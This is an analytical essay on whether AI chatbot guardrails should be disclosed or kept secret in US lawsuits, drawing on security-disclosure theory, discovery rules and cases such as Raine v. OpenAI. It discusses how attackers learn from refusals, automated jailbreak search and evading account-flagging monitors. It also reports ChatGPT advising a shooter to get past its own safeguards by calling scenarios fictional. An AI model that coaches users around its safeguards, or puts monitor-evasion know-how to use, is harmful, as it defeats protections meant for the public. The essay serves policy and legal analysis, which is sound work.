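In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the second, who has seen the hole or heard about it. Whether hiding a defence helps therefore depends on the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender changes the defence.

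CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* summarises Swire's argument: secrecy does little when attackers can probe a system easily, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that Swire had failed to prove this. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) is much more favourable, but still calls a later version of the model only "semi-mathematical", because its variables take values like high and low instead of numbers. The model is quite useful as a checklist for chatbots, though it works less well as a theory.

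A chatbot's users can send millions of prompts, but a million copies of the same jailbreak amount to one attempt. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that the attempts in large automated attacks, such as worms, have typically all failed or all succeeded against a given target, and analyses what happens when AI lets each attempt differ from the others. He concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential growth on the attacking side.

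If three independent layers each let through one harmful request in 100, one in a million gets past all three, so an attacker who tries a million different prompts can expect about one success. With a fourth such layer, the attacker would need 100 million prompts. The protection is weaker if the layers are not independent, or if attackers can tell which layer stopped them and so defeat the layers one at a time. Account bans leave each attacker only a few attempts, which restores some of the conditions of a first attack.

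How much attackers can learn by testing a defence varies a lot from layer to layer. Swire contrasts a pit, which everyone can see after someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which a trespasser may walk past every night without noticing. A live classifier is like the pit, because a refusal shows that the prompt triggered a safeguard. Offline monitoring is more like the camera, because an attacker can send a hundred prompts without learning that the ninetieth raised a flag, and even a ban doesn't reveal which conversation caused it. The rules for flagging accounts are therefore worth hiding for much longer than the architecture of a live classifier, and courts could reasonably protect them more strictly. The hidden guardrail that Fable 5 launched with was also like the camera, and neither attackers nor honest researchers could see it.

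Attackers mostly benefit from communicating with each other. A jailbreak is text, so anyone can post, translate or sell it. In Swire's example, a trespasser radios friends about a pit protecting a house, and they post its location on an internet bulletin board. But defenders can read public posts too, so attackers who want a jailbreak to last have a reason to keep it to themselves. The jailbreaks in public circulation are therefore probably not the most dangerous.

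The fourth variable, how much the defender changes the defence between attacks, is the one a chatbot company controls best. If the defence changes unpredictably, even a complete description of last week's version is useless to an attacker. A company can retrain its classifiers or switch between several of them at random. How much this changes the defence is uncertain, since a retrained classifier may keep its old blind spots. A developer that wants to claim its old documents are harmless should be able to show that old attacks fail against the new version.

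Disclosure can help defenders as well as attackers. Swire's 2004 article sorts situations into four types by how much disclosure helps each side, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The guardrail examples below are not Swire's, and some could arguably belong to a different type.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
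| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that a classifier exists | Open source: how the developer tests its guardrails |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: which behaviour gets an account flagged | Information sharing: weaknesses nobody has fixed |

Most disputes are about the bottom right box. Publicly disclosing an unfixed weakness is dangerous, but telling the right people is useful, so the readers should be chosen carefully. Swire expects publication to do the most good when many unknown third parties need the information to protect themselves and nobody can reach them privately. This applies to users of widely installed software, but not to a guardrail on a company's own servers, which only the company can repair.

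### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate, by confusing honest people. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this with the example of a bank. Loan applicants adjust whatever they can to look creditworthy, for instance by changing how many credit cards they hold, and a sensible bank allows for this by raising the bar. If the bank publishes its rule, *f*, applicants respond to *f*. If it doesn't, they form a rough idea of the rule, *f̂*, from what happened to their friends, and respond to that. The paper defines

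price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where the first term is the bank's share of wrong decisions when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its share when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the bank would make better decisions if it published.

This can happen because the raised bar obliges even qualified applicants to make some adjustment. Those who have the wrong idea of the rule adjust the wrong thing, or stop just short. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule the "enlargement set", and prove that secrecy moves all of them in the same direction, from approval to refusal. Where an applicant deserved the loan, secrecy has created a mistake, and where the applicant didn't, it has prevented one. The mistakes it prevents can't outnumber the mistakes the bank makes under a published rule, so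 the price must be positive whenever

share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × err(*f*, *f*)

For example, if the published rule gets 3% of cases wrong and 10% of people are in the enlargement set, secrecy adds at least four percentage points of error.

The researchers tested this with simulated applicants on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the bank refused roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule, so people with few connections did worst. The paper also gives examples in which secrecy improves the bank's decisions.

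A biologist whose harmless question sets off a classifier is in much the same position as the qualified applicant. If the policy were published, the biologist might see which part of the question caused the trouble and rephrase it. But the price of opacity counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad, which makes little sense for a weapons guardrail. Suppose secrecy causes 1,000 needless refusals for every dangerous answer it prevents. Based on error rates alone, the developer should publish the policy. Most people would probably disagree, because they think one dangerous answer about biological weapons is worse than 1,000 needless refusals.

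The result also depends on the classifier being built to withstand people who know the rule, and few guardrails are. Part of the bank's difficulty is that it can't predict how applicants will respond to a secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm that knows how people will respond can train its classifier accordingly, and a company that stores its users' conversations is much closer to knowing this than the bank is. Their work is a decent argument for publishing the written policy on everyday subjects, where most of the people affected are honest, but a weak one for publishing the internals of a weapons classifier.

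### When fear of gaming justifies secrecy

Companies and governments often defend secret algorithms by saying that people would otherwise game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think this is usually exaggerated. Algorithms rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for what the decision maker really wants to know, and disclosure causes harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

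- The proxy is only loosely tied to what it stands for.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

Most of their examples fail at least one of these conditions. A short applicant for a shelf-stacking job can't get taller after learning that the employer's algorithm considers height. A borrower who starts paying debts on time after learning that this raises a credit score has become a better borrower.

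Guardrails are much more vulnerable to gaming by this test. The wording of a prompt is a loose proxy for what the user will do with the answer, though the wording of the answer is a tighter one, because an answer that gives working instructions must contain them in some form. Users control every word they type, and rewording a prompt takes little effort and carries little risk unless the attempts could endanger their account. A disguised request for a nerve agent is also as dangerous as an undisguised one. Fear of gaming is therefore a serious argument for secrecy here, unlike in mortgage decisions, for example. The fourth condition still helps distinguish harmful rewording from harmless rewording, since a biologist who rewords a harmless question is only correcting the classifier's mistake.

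Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complicated algorithms are hard to game, because people would have to understand how hundreds of features combine and then change many of them together. This was reasonable for parole and credit in 2019, but it gives little reassurance about jailbreaks, because an attacker can search for them with a program that tries thousands of variations and keeps the ones that score best, without understanding how the guardrail works.

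Their advice on partial disclosure is sounder. A decision maker can usually disclose what its algorithm is meant to predict, because nobody can game that choice, and outsiders can then debate whether it is the right target. It can also often list the features the algorithm uses without giving their weights, as credit bureaus do, or say where the training data came from without releasing it. A guardrail developer could likewise disclose what its classifier counts as harm and how it produced its examples, while keeping the examples and the weights secret.

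They also ask why a decision maker might prefer secrecy. A weak proxy is easy to game, so a company with a bad algorithm can truthfully say that disclosure would be dangerous, and secrecy hides how bad the algorithm is. Swire uses economics to reach a similar conclusion, and expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. The alternative is to improve the proxy. A software company that screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions has to keep that secret. If it switches to their grades in programming courses, it can say so and perhaps get better-trained applicants. Anthropic's move to a classifier that reads questions and answers together was an improvement of this kind. When a developer says that its guardrail would not survive disclosure, a court might reasonably ask what it would cost to build one that would.

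### A break-even calculation

Disclosure that helps attackers may still lower the total risk if readers find enough flaws. A simple formula gives the number they would need to find. The values below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real guardrail.

Let q0 be the chance of a serious bypass in a given year if the developer discloses nothing, and q1 the chance if the details reach attackers. Let L be the chance that they do reach attackers after the developer shows them to someone. Let r be the share of the risk that disappears because reviewers find flaws and the developer repairs them. After disclosure, the yearly risk is

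(1 − r) × [(1 − L) × q0 + L × q1]

This is lower than q0 when

r > 1 − q0 / [(1 − L) × q0 + L × q1]

Suppose the risk is 20% if the documents stay secret (q0 = 0.2) and 50% if they get out (q1 = 0.5). If the developer shows them to a small circle with a 5% chance of a leak (L = 0.05), the risk before any repairs rises from 20% to 21.5%, and reviewers need to remove only about 7% of it to make disclosure worthwhile. If the developer publishes the documents, L is 1, and reviewers have to remove 60%. The required reduction depends only on L and the ratio of q1 to q0, so it is small for a guardrail that is already weak when secret. If q0 were 0.45, reviewers would need to remove only 10% of the risk to justify publication.

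| Guardrail | Small circle (L = 0.05) | Wide circle (L = 0.25) | Publication (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (q0 = 0.2, q1 = 0.5) | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| Weak (q0 = 0.45, q1 = 0.5) | under 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Strong only while secret (q0 = 0.02, q1 = 0.5) | 55% | 86% | 96% |

The last row describes a system that depends on secrecy, which Kerckhoffs warned against. Its developer has the strongest case for refusing to disclose, but would also lose the most if a single dishonest employee leaked the details, a risk the formula leaves out. A developer whose guardrail works nearly as well when attackers know the details has a ratio close to 1 and can disclose almost anything. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates of 76% against one defence without knowledge of it and 95% with that knowledge. Those rates would give a ratio of 1.25 and a break-even of 20% for publication, although they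 measure success in a laboratory test, not the yearly chance of disaster.

The value of r depends on whether the people who see the disclosed material can report flaws to the developer, which the formula does not take into account. Government testers can report what they find, and the developer can repair it. In a lawsuit, r may be close to zero, because the plaintiff's lawyers and experts may be allowed to use the documents only for the case and so be unable to tell the developer's engineers about a flaw. In the moderate example, disclosure then raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points without any offsetting reduction. Ten separate lawsuits, each with an independent 5% chance of a leak, would together have about a 40% chance of at least one leak and would raise the yearly risk from 20% to 32%. A court could increase r by letting experts report flaws to the developer for repair.

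Strict secrecy can backfire. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting weaknesses in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial where they were expert witnesses. He writes that this forced them to publish their attacks in the days before the hearing on the gag order. The report was downloaded more than 110,000 times.

The calculation leaves out deterrence and compensation, two of the main reasons for having lawsuits. A developer that expects a court to read its test results may build a better guardrail, which lowers q0 before any disclosure. It may also write less down. Someone injured because a guardrail failed may be unable to prove it without the documents, whether or not disclosing them makes future users safer.

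## How a court decides whether guardrails must be handed over

In US federal courts, a judge ruling on a demand for guardrail documents asks whether they bear on the case and whether getting them is worth the burden. The judge doesn't weigh the chance of a leak against the number of flaws that readers might find. Danger to the public can count as part of the burden, but the developer has to raise it and support it with evidence.

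### From request to order

Federal discovery starts with an exchange between the lawyers. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the plaintiff requests material in writing, such as every test of a chatbot's self-harm classifier since 2024. The developer normally has 30 days to agree or object. It must give specific reasons for an objection and state whether it is holding anything back. If the two sides can't settle the dispute, the plaintiff can ask the court to order production by filing a motion to compel under Rule 37.

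A magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial disputes on a district judge's behalf, often decides the motion. The losing side can object under Rule 72 to the district judge, who will overturn the order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. A developer ordered to hand over its guardrails therefore has a poor chance of winning its objection.

Under Rule 26(b)(1), the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged (as confidential legal advice is, for example), and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance is a fairly low bar, since a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

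In a suit over a death, the importance of the issues, the money at stake, and each side's access to evidence and resources all tend to favour the family, because the developer is rich and holds nearly all the evidence. The developer can still argue that the guardrail details would resolve little, or that the burden of handing them over is too great. Burden usually means the company's own cost of searching and copying, whereas a leaked weakness would mostly hurt people outside the case. But courts weighed the privacy of ChatGPT's users in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, so a judge could probably consider the future victims of a jailbreak too.

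Developers will also call their guardrails trade secrets. Rule 26(c) lets a judge, for good cause, order that a trade secret not be revealed, or be revealed only in a specified way. Typically the owner must first show that the information is secret and that disclosing it would do harm. The other side must then show that it needs the information, and the judge weighs that need against the harm.

In two older cases, the outcome depended on whether the people suing needed the trade secret to prove their case. In 1985 a federal judge in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its secret formula to the lawyers and experts of bottlers who were suing it, because the dispute was about whether Diet Coke counted as the same product under their contracts. In 1992 a California appeals court applied a similar test in an injury case against the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone and ruled against disclosure,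 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they needed the company's rubber formulas to prove that a tyre was defective.

### What a design-defect claim needs to know

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The state's discovery rules differ in detail from the federal ones but raise much the same questions. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used in ChatGPT, was defectively designed, in part because it lacked a guardrail. It alleges that OpenAI's systems refused requests for copyrighted text but never ended a conversation about self-harm, although the company had the means to do so.

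California law offers two ways to prove a design defect, and the lawyers rely on both. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the conversations may be nearly enough to show this. Or the court can ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible. For this second test, California's Supreme Court held in 1978 that once the plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. OpenAI could hardly do that without discussing its guardrails. It might avoid the problem by persuading the court that ChatGPT isn't a "product". The complaint asserts that it is one, without supporting argument.

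According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. A photograph he uploaded on the day he died scored 0%. The lawyers wrote this before any discovery, so they had presumably run the family's copy of the conversations through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The live system could have recorded different scores at the time, and only OpenAI's logs would show whether it did.

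In this case, the threshold at which the system was supposed to act could decide what kind of failure the jury is looking at. If the threshold was 50%, the system failed 181 times, and if it was 90%, it failed 23 times. If OpenAI had set no self-harm score that would stop a conversation, the classifier didn't fail, and the complaint is about a decision by the company. Yet the threshold is nearly useless to an attacker who can't see live scores.

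The family also wants to show what OpenAI knew. Its lawyers point to the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. They argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it. They also allege that OpenAI's written rules told the model both to refuse self-harm requests and to assume that users had good intentions. Dated test reports and drafts of the rules would largely confirm or refute these claims, so nobody would need the classifier's weights.

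OpenAI has filed its response to the complaint. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, outside the public record. By 17 December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. OpenAI's update doesn't mention any order about guardrail documents, though the case may well have progressed since.

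Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits of this kind against OpenAI in October 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. To decide whether that is true, a court would need to know which protections were off and who had agreed to it. That information is much less useful to an attacker than knowing how the protections work.

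### X Corp. v. Apple

In the most detailed recent ruling on access to an AI company's internals, the court sided with the company. X Corp. and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They claim the deal was exclusive and unlawfully shut out rivals such as Grok. On 5 January 2026 they filed a motion to compel disclosure of, among other things, OpenAI's source code, the human-readable text of its software.

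X and xAI argued that they needed the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once, and to rebut any defence that this wasn't feasible. OpenAI replied that the code was irrelevant and that it had offered enough without it. It had already produced technical documents on its application programming interfaces, which other software uses to connect to its models. It also offered a choice of two stipulations, which are agreements that bind the parties for the rest of the case, but the plaintiffs accepted neither. One would have barred both sides from using proprietary source code as evidence, and the other would have barred anyone from arguing that source code made integration infeasible.

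Magistrate Judge Hal Ray heard argument on X and xAI's request for the code on 21 January and refused it the next day. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026), he accepted that the party resisting discovery must justify its objection. But he found the code irrelevant because he couldn't see how it bore on whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the code were relevant. He would not order anyone to produce material this sensitive unless the requesting party showed that it had first tried to get the information it needed from other sources. X and xAI had not done so, though they still had plenty of opportunity.

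A guardrail developer would certainly quote that last point. A family that began by demanding a classifier's weights would, on Ray's approach, have to go back and try policies, test reports and engineers' testimony. I

 would be wrong, though, to treat this as settled law.

Ray had already found the code irrelevant, so he didn't need the rule to reach his result. He cited no earlier case for the rule, and other courts don't have to follow a magistrate judge's order. It also mattered that the parties were competitors. Ray observed that the code would be "of great interest" to the plaintiffs, but a bereaved family suing over a chatbot would have no competing product to improve with it.

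OpenAI also gave up little by offering to stipulate, because it could concede that Grok would have worked on an iPhone and still deny that anyone had broken competition law. But conceding in Raine that a safer design was feasible would give away a large part of the case.

### Tremblay and the 20 million conversations

A year earlier, in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a federal court in California had ordered OpenAI to hand over a training dataset that was just as closely held. The plaintiffs were authors who claimed that the company had trained GPT-4 on their books without permission. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, describes the dispute over the dataset, called English Colang. OpenAI had already produced two other datasets, and from this one it offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. The plaintiffs said that this would miss some of the copying.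 OpenAI answered that producing everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system.

On 27 January 2025 the court ordered production of the complete dataset. It addressed the security concern by sealing the dataset's size and technical specifications and telling the parties to file an updated security protocol, also under seal.

The Texas and California orders are fairly easy to reconcile. The alleged copying took place in the dataset, so no summary could replace it. X and xAI wanted code to rebut an argument that OpenAI was willing to drop. The Coca-Cola and tyre cases differ in the same way.

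Whether a court orders disclosure of guardrails therefore depends largely on what the plaintiff says went wrong. If a family claims that a classifier missed a teenager's messages because its training examples contained no teenage slang, the training data is the alleged defect, and Tremblay would be the closer precedent. If the family claims that the classifier worked but wasn't connected to anything that could end a conversation, the training data hardly matters, and the judge could refuse to order its disclosure on much the same grounds as Ray.

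Courts can also grant only part of what a plaintiff requests. In Kadrey v. Meta, another copyright case that Debevoise describes, the judge ordered discovery about the datasets Meta had used for fine-tuning but found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size.

In the newspapers' copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) told the district judge, Sidney Stein, that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with proportionality, but he upheld the order. According to the National Law Review, he found that users were protected well enough by the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

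Those safeguards protect privacy much better than security. Twenty million conversations are at most 0.2% of tens of billions, so any one user is unlikely to be among them. But an attacker doesn't need any particular conversation, and even with names removed, a sample that large would contain many refusals and the prompts that caused them. Of the three safeguards, only the protective order would do much to stop someone from using the logs to study the guardrails.

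### The objection that disclosure helps attackers

None of these rulings decided whether a developer can withhold guardrail details because disclosing them would help jailbreakers. A limited search of the lawsuits alleging harm by OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot company Character.AI found no ruling on that question, though one may exist.

The closest decision in a harm suit came on 3 December 2026 and concerned what the public may read. Victims, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's "blanket" request to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions of advice on making explosives and other weapons.

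OpenAI reportedly based its arguments on privacy law, a police investigation and a statute on electronic communications. The reported arguments did not include the risk of helping jailbreakers, even though the magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by calling violent scenarios fictional. That trick is so widely known that keeping it secret would do little for security. A log containing a new, unfixed jailbreak would be a harder case, but Corley's treatment of the weapons advice suggests that a judge might remove those passages and release the rest.

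United States v. Google offers a closer parallel to the security argument. After the court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the government asked it to make Google share data with qualified competitors. The list included a spam score for each web page in Google's index, which indicates how likely the page is to be trying to trick the search engine. Google has argued on appeal that exposing these scores would make manipulation easier at scale, according to Zulekha, who writes for a search-marketing blog. The 

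 had argued in its brief that competitors could receive index data without undue risk of reverse engineering.

Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share the spam scores, but he limited the index data to a single snapshot and left out some of the ranking signals the government wanted. Under the licence required by his final judgment, recipients may not sell or pass on the data unless the court or a technical committee agrees. He treated the danger as a reason to control how much Google shared and with whom, rather than as a reason to refuse disclosure. The appeals are still pending, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

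Google had already lost, and the sharing was meant to restore competition, so the government didn't have to show that it needed the scores to prove anything. A plaintiff in discovery does have to show that need, which makes guardrail documents harder to obtain. But the plaintiff would be asking for a more limited use, since its experts would look at the documents for one case, while Google's competitors will use the data in their businesses. A spam score is also a result, not the formula behind it, so the scores are more like a classifier's logs than its weights.

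### Where Congress has protected detection rules

In a few fields, Congress has settled the question in advance. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and federal law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a report. A customer who sues the bank can't get the report through discovery, even under a protective order, but can usually get the ordinary records of the underlying transactions. Courts have disagreed about how far this prohibition extends to a bank's internal monitoring and investigation files.

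Tax law protects the rule for detecting cheats as well as its results. Under 26 U.S.C. 6103(b)(2), no law requires the government to disclose the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit, or the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this provision in 1981, after two researchers sued for data from the tax agency's audits.

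A developer could cite both laws as evidence that Congress takes this kind of harm seriously. But neither law covers chatbots, so the developer couldn't rely on them, and a plaintiff would reply that Congress protects detection rules explicitly when it wants to. The reasons behind the laws also apply only partly to guardrails. A taxpayer can dispute a bill without knowing why the agency chose that return, whereas the Raines' case depends partly on what OpenAI's classifier flagged. A public official also decides whether disclosure would impair tax enforcement, but for a guardrail, the company being sued would make that judgement about its own product.

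The government has stronger protections for its own secrets. If a plaintiff asked for the nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic, the government could step in and claim a privilege that the company doesn't have.

### Testing the objection

A judge would probably first ask exactly what harm the developer fears. Federal courts generally reject broad predictions of harm that come without examples. In July 2025, in the newspapers' case, OpenAI asked to seal parts of filings that it said contained "technological markers that pose data security threats". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. The public has a claim to see what parties file in court, so sealing is harder to get than limits on discovery. The same argument might therefore do better against a request to show documents to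 a dozen people, though the developer would still need facts to support it.

An engineer's sworn statement could identify the document, the attack it would make easier, whether the flaw is still open and how long a repair would take. Red-team results with and without access to the document would also help, because the few published comparisons vary too much for a judge to assume a huge or trivial effect. If the developer has replaced the guardrail, it should also have to explain why revealing the old version is still dangerous.

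A judge can avoid some of the worst security risks, without having to measure them, by excluding guardrails that are irrelevant to the case. If the dispute is about whether ChatGPT should have ended a conversation about suicide, the judge can exclude the guardrails against biological weapons. This is harder if one classifier covers both subjects, but the developer can often still produce the self-harm rules and results separately.

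The judge can then ask whether something less sensitive would do. An error rate exposes the least about the guardrails, but it is often also the least informative substitute. GPT-4o scored 100% under one test method and 73.5% under another, so a family given only the first figure would have been badly misled. To be useful, a figure has to come with the test method and date, and preferably a sample of the questions.

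Plaintiffs may also distrust any substitute that the developer prepares. The National Law Review notes that an offer to run a search and hand over the results can look like "control-shifting", because the other side can't check whether the search was complete or try a different one. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. Even as accusations, these show why a judge might hesitate to let a defendant choose the evidence against it. One compromise is for the plaintiffs' expert to write the test conversations and the developer to run them on the version of the system that the victim used, if the developer has kept a copy.

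The table applies these tests to a case like Raine. The last column is a prediction, not a record of rulings.

| Request | Bearing on the claim | Less sensitive substitute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's conversations and their scores | Direct: what the system detected | None that is complete | Produce |
| Thresholds at the time, and what they triggered | Direct: whether the system failed or nobody told it to act | A sworn statement, if nobody disputes it | Produce |
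| Self-harm test reports | High: what the company knew | Summary figures with the method and sample questions | Produce, with tighter limits on unfixed flaws |
| Classifier's training data | Depends on whether the plaintiff blames the data | A sample, or searches that the plaintiff designs | Uncertain |
| Classifier's weights | Usually low | The plaintiff's own test conversations, run by the developer | Refuse unless the substitutes fail |
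| Biology and cybersecurity guardrails | None | None needed | Refuse |

The details that matter most to the family usually differ from those that would most help an attacker. Unfixed weaknesses are the main exception, because a report of one may be the best evidence that the company knew about a danger.

### Pleading the guardrail and hiding it

Whatever the size of the security risk, plaintiffs can argue that a company shouldn't be allowed to tell a jury its guardrails are excellent and then stop the other side from examining them. Courts developed this principle, usually phrased as a rule against using a privilege as both a sword and a shield, mainly for legal advice. A defendant who claims to have acted in good faith because a lawyer approved the plan generally has to reveal what the lawyer said.

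The principle should apply at least as strongly to trade secrets, which the law protects less than legal advice. In its statement on the Raine case, OpenAI wrote, "We have safeguards in place to help people, especially teens". If its lawyers tell the jury the same thing, the family can fairly ask what those safeguards were in April 2025 and how often they worked.

A developer can avoid this by saying nothing about its guardrails, much as OpenAI offered to keep its source code out of the Texas case. But where the manufacturer has to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, silence could badly weaken its defense, because OpenAI would have to defend GPT-4o without describing the measures that were supposed to make it safe.

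The fairness argument justifies disclosing only what the other side needs to test the developer's own claims. If OpenAI says only that ChatGPT gave Adam the number of a crisis line, the jury can check the transcripts. If it says that its classifier catches 99% of dangerous messages, the family's expert will need the test questions and the scoring method, and perhaps the chance to run new questions. The argument doesn't give the public a right to the same documents, and a judge who orders production still has to decide who may read them and where.

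## Protective orders, code rooms and how they leak

When a US judge orders a developer to produce guardrail documents, a protective order usually sets out who may read them and where. The two sides' lawyers generally draft the order and the judge signs it, so it tends to guard against whatever the lawyers were worried about. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, they seem to have worried mostly about rival AI companies. The terms protect less well against someone who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT.

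### One file under the authors' order

Suppose OpenAI had to produce a file listing the scores at which its self-harm classifier acts, under the rules that govern the authors' copyright cases. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) sets those rules. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it on 19 March 2025, so it is no longer just a proposal.

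OpenAI would first choose one of three labels. "Confidential" covers ordinary business secrets. "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only" covers extremely sensitive material whose disclosure "would create a substantial risk of serious harm". "Highly Confidential – Source Code" applies the same test to code, formulas and detailed engineering specifications. A threshold file would probably get the third label, while an email that mentions the threshold might get only the second. The authors could challenge either label before the judge.

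OpenAI can get a confidentiality label only if disclosure is restricted by law or would harm the "business, commercial, financial or personal interests" of OpenAI or of someone to whom it owes confidentiality. Harm to a stranger from a jailbreak doesn't qualify. OpenAI could probably still get the label by arguing that jailbreaks hurt its business, but the judge would then be weighing the company's interests and not the public's safety. A protective order written for guardrails should name danger to the public as a ground for secrecy.

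Apart from the court and its staff, the main readers of the file would be the authors' outside lawyers and up to three outside experts. Material marked "attorneys' eyes only" can be open to more people than the label suggests. In the newspapers' cases, the *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lets each side name up to five in-house lawyers to read such material. It also lets four named people at The New York Times, including its publisher and its chief executive, read much of what Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, marks that way. A separate order covers source code in those cases.

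Before an expert sees the threshold file, the authors' lawyers have to investigate the expert and sign a declaration. The expert must never have worked or consulted for a direct competitor of OpenAI, which the authors' order defines as any company that develops AI "models, tools, or services" to sell or offer to the public. Nearly everyone who has built guardrails professionally fails this test, as do former OpenAI employees. An expert who fails can still get access, but the lawyers must tell OpenAI who it is and why, and OpenAI then has ten days to ask the judge to refuse. Nobody has to check how well the expert secures their laptop or whether they regularly publish jailbreaks.

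The expert reads the file in what lawyers call a code room. OpenAI loads it onto a computer with no network connection, normally at its own offices or its lawyers'. It gets five business days' notice of the first visit. Visitors leave their phones and cameras outside. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. The expert can type notes that include variable names but no lines of code, and can ask for printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages. OpenAI supplies three stamped paper copies, which the recipients must keep locked up and move only by hand or courier.

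These rules suit source code, which is long and has to be copied accurately to be worth stealing. They would suit a classifier's weights even better, since nobody can memorise millions of numbers. A threshold is a single number that the expert will remember without notes, but an attacker can do little with it. A description of an unfixed weakness can be nearly as short and is far more dangerous. A code room protects such a description mainly by limiting how many people read it.

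The code room is also a poor place to find out whether a guardrail works. The expert can search the code and ask OpenAI to install review software, but no clause gives them the right to run the classifier on test conversations.

Within 60 days of the end of the case, including all appeals, everyone must return or destroy the file and certify that they did. But lawyers may keep archive copies of expert reports, exhibits and their own work, so a report that quotes the threshold could stay in a law firm's storage for decades. The order would still cover that report, and a court can punish a wilful violation as contempt.

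Someone who discloses protected material by mistake has to tell OpenAI immediately and try to get it back. The duty to report a data breach covers only personal information, such as social security numbers. A law firm that lost the threshold file to hackers could therefore argue that it had not "disclosed" anything. A guardrail order should explicitly require immediate notice of hacks too, because the developer would need to start changing its defences the same day.

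### From the code room to the courtroom

The public has no general right to read what the two sides exchange in discovery. The Supreme Court held in Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984) that a judge who finds good cause can stop a party from publishing what it learned only through discovery. This changes when a lawyer attaches a document to a motion, because the public has a right of access to the material judges base their decisions on.

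The authors' order states that "there is no presumption that Protected Discovery Material will be filed" under seal. If the authors' lawyers wanted to attach the threshold file to a motion, they would ask the court to seal it because OpenAI had labelled it. OpenAI would then have five business days to justify sealing it, and the label alone wouldn't be enough.

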